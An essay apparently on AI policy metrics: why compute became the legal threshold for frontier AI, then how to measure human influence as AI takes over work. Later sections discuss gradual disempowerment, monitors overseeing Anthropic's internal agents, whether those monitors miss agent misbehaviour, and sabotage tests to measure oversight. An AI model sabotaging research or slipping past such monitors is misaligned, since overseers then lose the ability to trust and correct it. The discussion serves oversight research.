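| Metric | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of circumvention | Known before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes |
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No |
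| Capability evaluations | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No |

Only the parameter count comes close to compute as an early filter, but a developer can change it a lot without changing the model's abilities much. Mixture-of-experts designs raise the count, and pruning lowers it by removing parameters that contribute little. On these ratings, parameters would make a reasonable supporting test, and lawmakers used them that way. Biden's order mentioned tens of billions of parameters in its definition of a dual-use model, and the EU lists parameters among the criteria for designation.

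But Heim and Koessler support compute thresholds, and they wrote after the US and the EU had already chosen compute. Their ranking doesn't show that the drafters made the same comparison. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) argues that policymakers have seriously considered only a few of the possible metrics, and that researchers still disagree about whether compute is a good one. Lawmakers may have chosen compute partly because they considered few alternatives.

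### The experts who promoted it

Experts helped bring compute into American policy. Ben Buchanan worked on the chip controls inside the White House, and RAND contributed to Biden's executive order. Their involvement explains how compute reached the drafters, but not why the drafters chose it over the many other measures experts had suggested.

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments measure AI themselves. Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, later co-wrote the white paper that suggested 10^26. The 2021 paper argued that AI's policy problems are not "inherently illegible", because researchers and companies constantly produce data that governments could collect. It gave the example of Gender Shades, a 2018 project that found commercial facial-recognition systems worked less consistently for some genders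 and skin types. The National Institute of Standards and Technology then tested more than a hundred such systems and found significant differences between demographic groups.

They wanted governments to monitor investment, published papers, scores on research benchmarks, biases in products, the use of AI in different industries, and compute. They suggested estimating compute from research papers, mainly to see which kinds of research were becoming expensive and who could afford them. They did not propose a compute threshold. If expert support had been enough to make a measure a trigger for the largest models, some of their other measures might have become triggers too. Compute had the advantage that a developer could calculate it before training.

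Whittlestone and Clark thought governments should set the goals and keep the core data and tools, even if they paid universities or companies to do some of the work. Officials would then learn how the technology works and could reuse the tools when their questions changed. Without a government programme, they expected that governments would be caught by surprise and pass rushed, imprecise laws, and that companies would fund measurements that served their own commercial interests.

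Whittlestone and Clark's prediction about funding was only partly right. A foundation has paid for most of Epoch's work, but Epoch also takes money from AI developers. Whittlestone and Clark also assumed that governments could rely on public research and products that any customer could buy, without privileged access to company information. These sources are no longer enough to measure training compute, because the leading developers have largely stopped publishing the necessary details.

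### The hurry after ChatGPT

The chip controls came out a few weeks before ChatGPT, so the hurry that followed ChatGPT's release can't explain them. That hurry better explains the AI Act, although people who worked on the Act disagree about how much ChatGPT mattered. *The Frontiers of Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Lin, 2024) includes two of their accounts. Peter Ide-Kostic, an official in the European Parliament's secretariat, calls ChatGPT the main factor that showed the need to regulate highly capable general-purpose models. Dragoș Tudorache, who led the Parliament's negotiations alongside Brando Benifei, says the Parliament had decided to write special rules for foundation models about a month before ChatGPT's release, and that using ChatGPT then helped its members decide what those rules should be.

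Neither account explains the choice of compute. The Parliament's position of June 2023 covered all foundation models, so it didn't need a threshold. The negotiators needed one only when they had to compromise with governments that wanted much weaker rules. In early October the Commission suggested two tiers of duties. Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023) reports a Commission source's comment that the threshold was "not yet clear" but that "size could be a criterion". Nine weeks later, negotiators had agreed on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

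The EU negotiators seem to have borrowed from Biden's order. Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), a note dated 28 November, contains a draft threshold printed as "10~26", evidently meaning 10^26, the same figure as in the order Biden had signed four weeks earlier. The draft also uses the order's definition of a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Tudorache says the negotiators tried to keep their definitions close to American ones. They were probably discussing compute before the order, because Google argued against FLOP thresholds in a paper from October. But they needed a number and a definition quickly, and the order had both.

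The November draft had a second automatic trigger, for models with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), citing the news site Euractiv, describes the text as it stood nine days later. Only compute still triggered the classification automatically, and business users had become one of the criteria for case-by-case decisions. The reason may be that a developer can't count a model's users until after release. Haste doesn't explain the change, because the user threshold was just as ready for use.

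Tudorache said the compute criterion "might be totally irrelevant in one year's time" and that the Commission would have to keep adapting the rules. His doubts fit a quick compromise better than a careful search for the best metric.

Washington was also under pressure to act in 2026, after models such as Anthropic's Mythos exposed serious security weaknesses in software. California's law already had a threshold of 10^26 operations, but President Trump's order used the classified cyber benchmark instead and put security officials in charge of it. Daniel Remler, a fellow at the think tank CNAS, called it a mystery that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was not at least a co-lead on the benchmark, given its experience (CNAS, 2026). A group led by that centre might have chosen a different metric, so the case partly supports the explanation based on people. It also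 fits the explanation based on properties, because a voluntary review of finished models doesn't need a metric that is known before training.

### Acceptance by industry

Much of the industry objected to these rules. Nvidia fought the chip controls. Stanford CRFM (2023) reported that Mistral had "loudly raised concerns" about the cost of complying with the AI Act. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes whether to regulate foundation model developers as one of the most heavily lobbied questions in the negotiations.

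Tudorache recalls that some of the larger American companies first argued that foundation models needed no regulation, because responsibility lay with the businesses that built products on them. When they realised some duties were coming, they asked for flexibility. He thought they had a good argument, since there were no settled methods yet for meeting the new duties. The negotiators responded by letting companies use codes of practice.

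Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) opposed thresholds based on compute, users or training data, and preferred to regulate general-purpose AI only in high-risk applications. If the EU insisted on a special category for the most capable models, Google wanted performance tests to define it, much as crash tests are used for cars. But Google admitted that suitable tests were "not commonly established or defined" and wanted voluntary codes to develop them. The negotiators made compute the automatic trigger anyway. Google DeepMind staff had helped write the July white paper that gave 10^26 as an example, so even one company's researchers and lobbyists could favour different metrics.

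Companies may have tolerated the thresholds because most companies fell below them. Taylor Wessing (2023) expected the EU's stricter tier to affect mainly the leading providers, most of them from outside Europe, which could have made the compromise easier for France and Germany to accept. But the negotiators lowered the draft threshold from 10^26, which no known model exceeded, to 10^25, which GPT-4 probably exceeded. They would have kept the higher number if they had wanted to affect as few companies as possible.

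The number of firms affected also depends on where lawmakers set the threshold, whatever metric they use. Lawmakers could have spared most companies by setting a threshold of several hundred billion parameters. Industry acceptance may therefore help explain the level of a threshold, but it does little to explain why lawmakers chose compute.

### What the evidence cannot separate

The influence of experts is hard to separate from the properties of the metric, because experts promoted compute partly for those properties. A badly designed metric with strong support inside government, or a good one with no support, would help separate the two. Benchmarks are the closest example. Google backed them without success in 2023 and the federal government adopted one in 2026, but by then the tests, the purpose and the people in charge had all changed.

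The laws are also not independent cases, since the three state laws all go back to the figure in Biden's order, and the EU's November draft probably does too. The order and the chip controls came from the same administration. There may have been only two or three separate decisions to use computing power as a trigger, which is too few to measure how much each explanation contributed. Drafters' notes comparing compute with parameters would be more useful evidence than another state law with the same threshold.

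### The cost of an easy number

Training compute is easy to administer as a metric largely because it leaves out many of the things that make a model dangerous. A developer can estimate it before training because the estimate doesn't depend on how well the safety training will work or who will use the model. A regulator can compare two models without much expertise because the count doesn't depend on the quality of their data. A metric that included these factors would measure danger more accurately, but somebody would have to judge them or wait until the model was finished.

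According to ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, the people who wrote the rules called the thresholds an imperfect starting point. Critics thought the numbers were arbitrary. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if curing cancer took a model trained with 10^26 operations, though Biden's executive order would only have required the developer to report such a model.

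Officials have made some of the metrics more accurate, but this has added work. The 2026 chip rule's limit on memory bandwidth came with laboratory tests, and the Commission's rules on synthetic data make developers track more. A benchmark can measure a dangerous ability more directly, but *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that benchmarks often miss important capabilities, so the extra work doesn't guarantee a better result.

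*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* suggests that a threshold based on both compute and test results might work better than one based on compute alone, but no one could tell whether the law covered a model until the developer had trained it.

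## What this suggests for indicators of human influence

Training compute, chip performance and task horizons don't measure how much people still decide once AI is widely used. Some researchers want to measure that too, because they think people could gradually lose control of their societies without any company or AI system seizing it.

### How people could lose influence gradually

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, but Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that the systems have always needed people to run them. Companies need workers and pay them wages, so other companies make what those workers want to buy. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has to keep enough of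 them on its side.

If AI does most of the work, these systems depend on people much less. The paper compares the result to a "rentier state", a government that lives on oil revenue and can therefore ignore its citizens. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might ignore its citizens too, and with automated police it would have less to fear from protests. In culture, ideas that ruined the communities that held them have tended to die out with those communities, but that limit could weaken if AI systems created and spread ideas themselves.

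People can lose influence without anyone planning it. A company whose staff check every decision may lose to a competitor that lets AI decide, and countries face similar pressure. Protecting people's influence in the economy can also weaken their influence over the government. If a government taxes AI profits and pays an income to people who have lost their jobs, they can still buy things, but their income now comes from a government that no longer depends on them.

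People might even get richer in the process. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people live well but control a shrinking share of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs. Ordinary statistics could easily miss the relative kind, since output might rise and crime fall. The paper therefore proposes other measures:

| System | What to measure |
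|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of GDP; a separate AI share of GDP; the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes; AI spending that nobody supervises |
| Culture | The share of widely consumed content that people mostly create; how common and how deep people's relationships with AI are; AI's ability to persuade or to create new ideologies |
| State | The complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can understand it; AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces; whether democratic procedures still affect outcomes |

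The paper gives a current figure for only one of these indicators, labour's share of GDP. It leaves open how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, and at what point the loss of influence becomes critical.

### What the critics dispute

*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, accepts that people may stop earning wages but points out that some will still own capital. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If they earn wages, competition between them could push those wages down to the cost of running them, or governments could tax them at more than 50%. A small number of people would then be extremely rich and powerful. The notes treat this as a serious danger, but one of power concentrating among people rather than of everyone being disempowered.

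The disagreement depends partly on whether AI systems reliably do what people want. If they do, then according to the notes it is unclear why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose control, since they could ask an honest AI to warn them. The notes include a guess that scenarios in which everybody loses power despite reliable AI are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by unreliable AI. Two further arguments in the notes are that handing decisions to a reliable AI could be good for people, and that a gradual problem leaves time to respond.

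The same notes contain another version of the thesis, presented there as more convincing. In this version, about 20 leading AI companies compete, people come to accept that AI spends resources on its own aims, and most users prefer systems that play down the danger. Those who object keep some wealth but are a shrinking minority.

*Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit's answer to such criticism, argues that each proposed remedy relies on a system with the same weakness. A state can regulate the economy, and culture can influence the state, but all three are coming to depend less on people. This is a good reply to the proposal to tax AI income, because such a tax helps ordinary people only if the government still answers to them. It explains less well how the people at the very top would lose their power.

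*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalls while employers still need people for most jobs, much of the disempowerment argument no longer applies.

### Labour's share of income

Labour's share of GDP has the longest record of any candidate indicator. Kulveit and colleagues say it has been around 60% in the US for more than a century, so a large and lasting fall would be easy to see.

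Labour's share of income would be harder to interpret. Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays 60 in wages. AI raises output to 150 while wages stay at 60, so labour's share falls to 40% although nobody's pay has been cut. That could be relative disempowerment, or it could be harmless if the workers own shares in the companies that gained. Labour's share would fall to nearly zero both in the future that Kulveit and colleagues fear and in the one predicted in the critical notes. To tell the two apart, statisticians would need to know who owns the capital and whether the owners still control what AI does with it.

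The proposed AI share of GDP is meant to help with this, but it would be difficult to calculate. When a company uses AI to serve its customers, the revenue belongs to the company, so somebody would have to decide how much of it came from the AI rather than the staff, the brand and the buildings. The Stanford AI Index's investment figures have a simpler version of this problem.

### An agency that signs everything

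A government could also measure how many decisions AI makes without human review, but that number could mislead. A hypothetical agency makes 10,000 decisions a year on AI recommendations. An official signs every decision, but officials change only 1% of the recommendations, or 100. Because every decision has formal human involvement, the number made without review would be zero.

The signatures say almost nothing about influence, because an official can sign without reading. The 1% is more informative but ambiguous. The officials may agree with the AI because its recommendations are good, or because they have stopped checking. Three very different agencies could report the same figure:

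| | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones that officials correct | Right ones that officials change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good AI, careful officials | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Poor AI, inattentive officials | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |
| Good AI, officials who change cases at random | 100 | about 1 | about 99 |

An auditor could tell the three groups of officials apart by planting 200 wrong recommendations among the real ones and withdrawing them before they took effect. At the same rates, the careful officials would catch all 200, the inattentive ones about 20, and the random ones about two.

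A law that required officials to change at least 5% of recommendations would make the careful agency's decisions worse, because its officials would have to change 500 recommendations when only 100 were wrong.

Even the test with planted errors measures only what happens at the last step. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes control at the scale of humanity as a collective capacity to set and reset goals. On that view, the officials who wrote the agency's rules may have more influence than those who sign the decisions, and the politicians who can change the rules may have more still. They could lose that influence even if the reviewers still caught every error, for instance if nobody at the agency remembered how to handle a case without the AI.

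A person can also agree with an AI without losing influence to it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, distinguishes deference from what it calls situational disempowerment. A patient who follows a doctor's advice defers to the doctor but may still be pursuing their own goals.

### Anthropic's index of AI-led research

The most detailed current figures come from Anthropic's September 2026 paper *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

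For the first of these, Anthropic created an index using Epoch AI's automation scale, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

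Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based the index on internal work records, including Slack messages. Anthropic's own models did the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risk and that there is no standard method.

The share of work rated AL4 depends heavily on where raters draw the line between AL3 and AL4. If over 90% of the work is at AL3 or above and 26% is at AL4, then over 64% is at AL3. Rating a tenth of that work one level higher would raise the share that Claude leads from 26% to more than 32%. Rating errors are unlikely to explain a rise from under 1% to 26% if the raters applied the scale the same way in both months, but they could easily determine whether a rule with a 30% threshold takes effect.

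The index also measures who does the work, which isn't quite the same as who influences it. A researcher who sets the question and throws out bad results may shape a project more than one who writes all the code by hand. People still supervise at AL4, but how well they do so depends on things the 26% doesn't measure, such as whether they understand what the AI has done.

### How much of the agents' work people see

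Anthropic's figures on oversight resemble those of the invented agency. About 30,000 agents worked on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August, and an online monitor checked every action before the agent could carry it out. Of the more than one billion agent decisions Anthropic analysed from that month, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review and passed about 50 of them to people.

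People therefore saw about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts through this process. Staff also see the agents' work when they supervise a project, so these figures can't be used to calculate the share of decisions made without human review.

The monitor covers 100% of actions, much as the officials sign 100% of decisions, and its low blocking rate is as ambiguous as their 1%. The agents may rarely do anything wrong, or the monitor may miss most of their misbehaviour. Planting misbehaviour would help here too, by showing how much the monitor catches.

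### Outside checks on Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's claims about automated research at least twice. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined the company's February 2026 risk report. By then, Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of its autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff to judge whether its model could do a junior researcher's job.

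METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could freely share its most general conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

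This is better than a company's unsupported claim, since METR could say which findings depended on redacted evidence. But readers still have to trust METR's judgment, because they can't repeat its analysis as they can repeat the calculation of Llama 3.1 405B's training compute.

### Proposals for wider reporting

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed 14 metrics six months before Anthropic published its figures. Its senior author, Markus Anderljung, was also the lead author of the 2023 white paper that gave 10^26 FLOP as an example of a threshold. The 2026 paper's main concern is the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. A company with plenty of capable reviewers can still have a large gap if it doesn't use them.

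Several of their metrics would help to interpret Anthropic's index:

- Companies could instruct an AI to sabotage research in a controlled experiment and record how often their oversight systems catch it.
- They could compare the rate of defects in AI-written code that people had reviewed closely with the rate in code that they had not.
- Staff could report how AI was involved each time the company made a high-stakes decision, such as whether to release a model.
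- A permission list would show which actions AI systems may take without human approval.

Another metric is computing costs as a share of all spending on AI research. A company that spends $8 billion on computing and $2 billion on the rest of its AI research has a share of 80%. An accountant could check this share, but it would also rise if chips got more expensive or the company started a larger training run, even if its researchers did the same work.

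Chan and colleagues want governments to develop confidential reporting, possibly with only industry-wide totals made public. They suggest starting with AI's role in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI to subvert research, the use of computing power, and computing's share of spending. Confidentiality would make companies more willing to report, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to notice if officials misread or ignored the figures.

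*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown's CSET, says the available evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. OpenAI's proposed reporting law would make some of these releases compulsory. California's SB 53 covers the risks of models that only a company's staff use, but doesn't require companies to report what share of the research those models do.

### Which indicators could enter law

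The table below compares the candidate metrics on features that could help a metric become binding. Its entries are inferences, because no government is known to have tried any of them as a legal trigger.

| Candidate | Unit | Outside check | Natural cut-off | Legal power that could carry it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | Per cent of GDP | Yes, from national statistics | None | Tax and budget laws |
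| Planted errors that officials catch | Per cent | Yes, if an auditor plants them | None, though a government could set a minimum | A government's authority over its own agencies |
| AI research that AI leads | Per cent of work, on a scale that needs interpretation | Partial, as METR's redacted report shows | Perhaps the first area to reach AL5 | A new reporting law |
| Computing's share of research spending | Per cent of dollars | Yes, by accountants | None | A new reporting law |
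| Permission lists | None: a list of actions | Yes, by comparing the list with activity logs | Whether an action needs human approval | An extension of the state laws on risk frameworks |

A metric need not be ruled out because it lacks a natural cut-off, since compute had none either. But supporters of a compute threshold could start from the largest known training run, and the share of research that AI leads has a less obvious starting point. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) asks what value of such a metric would indicate excessive risk, and notes that Anthropic has not proposed a level at which its own figures would trigger limits.

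Another difficulty is that the share of research that AI led, unlike a model's training compute, becomes clear only after the work is done. Permission lists avoid this problem because a company has to decide what its agents may do before they do it. A law could therefore require human approval for certain actions, such as starting a large training run, and inspectors could check the logs. This makes permission lists the most promising candidate for binding use, even though they don't produce a number.

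A rule based on the index would also be easy to get around. If new duties began when AI led 30% of a company's research, the company could have staff approve a plan halfway through each task and call the work collaboration. Nvidia did something similar with its chips for China. The index would probably be more useful as evidence, because a company has less reason to distort a figure that doesn't trigger new duties.

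### Where the comparison with compute fails

Compute is an input that a few companies buy in large amounts. Sellers and buyers already track how much is used, and people who disagree about its importance can still agree on how to count it. Human influence, by contrast, is spread across millions of voters, workers, officials and customers, and nobody keeps track of it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* points out that humanity has no defined seat of authority and no explicit objectives, so a regulator has no single place to measure influence.

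There is also no agreement about what to count. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a scale for effective human agency from 0 (none) to 1 (strong influence). It acknowledges that any assessment requires judging which forms of influence matter and whose interests are represented, and that the scale doesn't specify how influence is distributed. If one family ran a country through perfectly obedient AI systems, human influence over that country could score close to 1 even though almost everyone living there had none.

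People who argue about compute thresholds mostly agree on which harms to prevent, such as biological attacks, but they disagree about whether less human involvement is a harm. The critical notes on gradual disempowerment argue that refusing to hand decisions to a well-behaved AI could be a grave mistake. Someone who holds that view could welcome a fall in the number of decisions that people review, which Kulveit and colleagues might see as a warning.

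Measuring political influence would also require governments to measure themselves, whereas for compute they collect figures from companies whose interests differ from theirs. A government that depended less on its citizens would have less reason to publish evidence of that. Theodore Porter argues that officials adopt strict numbers when outsiders distrust them, which suggests that courts, parliaments or independent auditors would have to demand these figures while they still had the power to do so.

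For these reasons, the share of AI research done by AI is the numerical indicator most likely to enter law first. Like compute, it concerns a few companies that already keep the necessary records. But it would provide very little information about wages, courts or what people read, and a legislature that adopted it could come to treat it as a measure of human influence in general.
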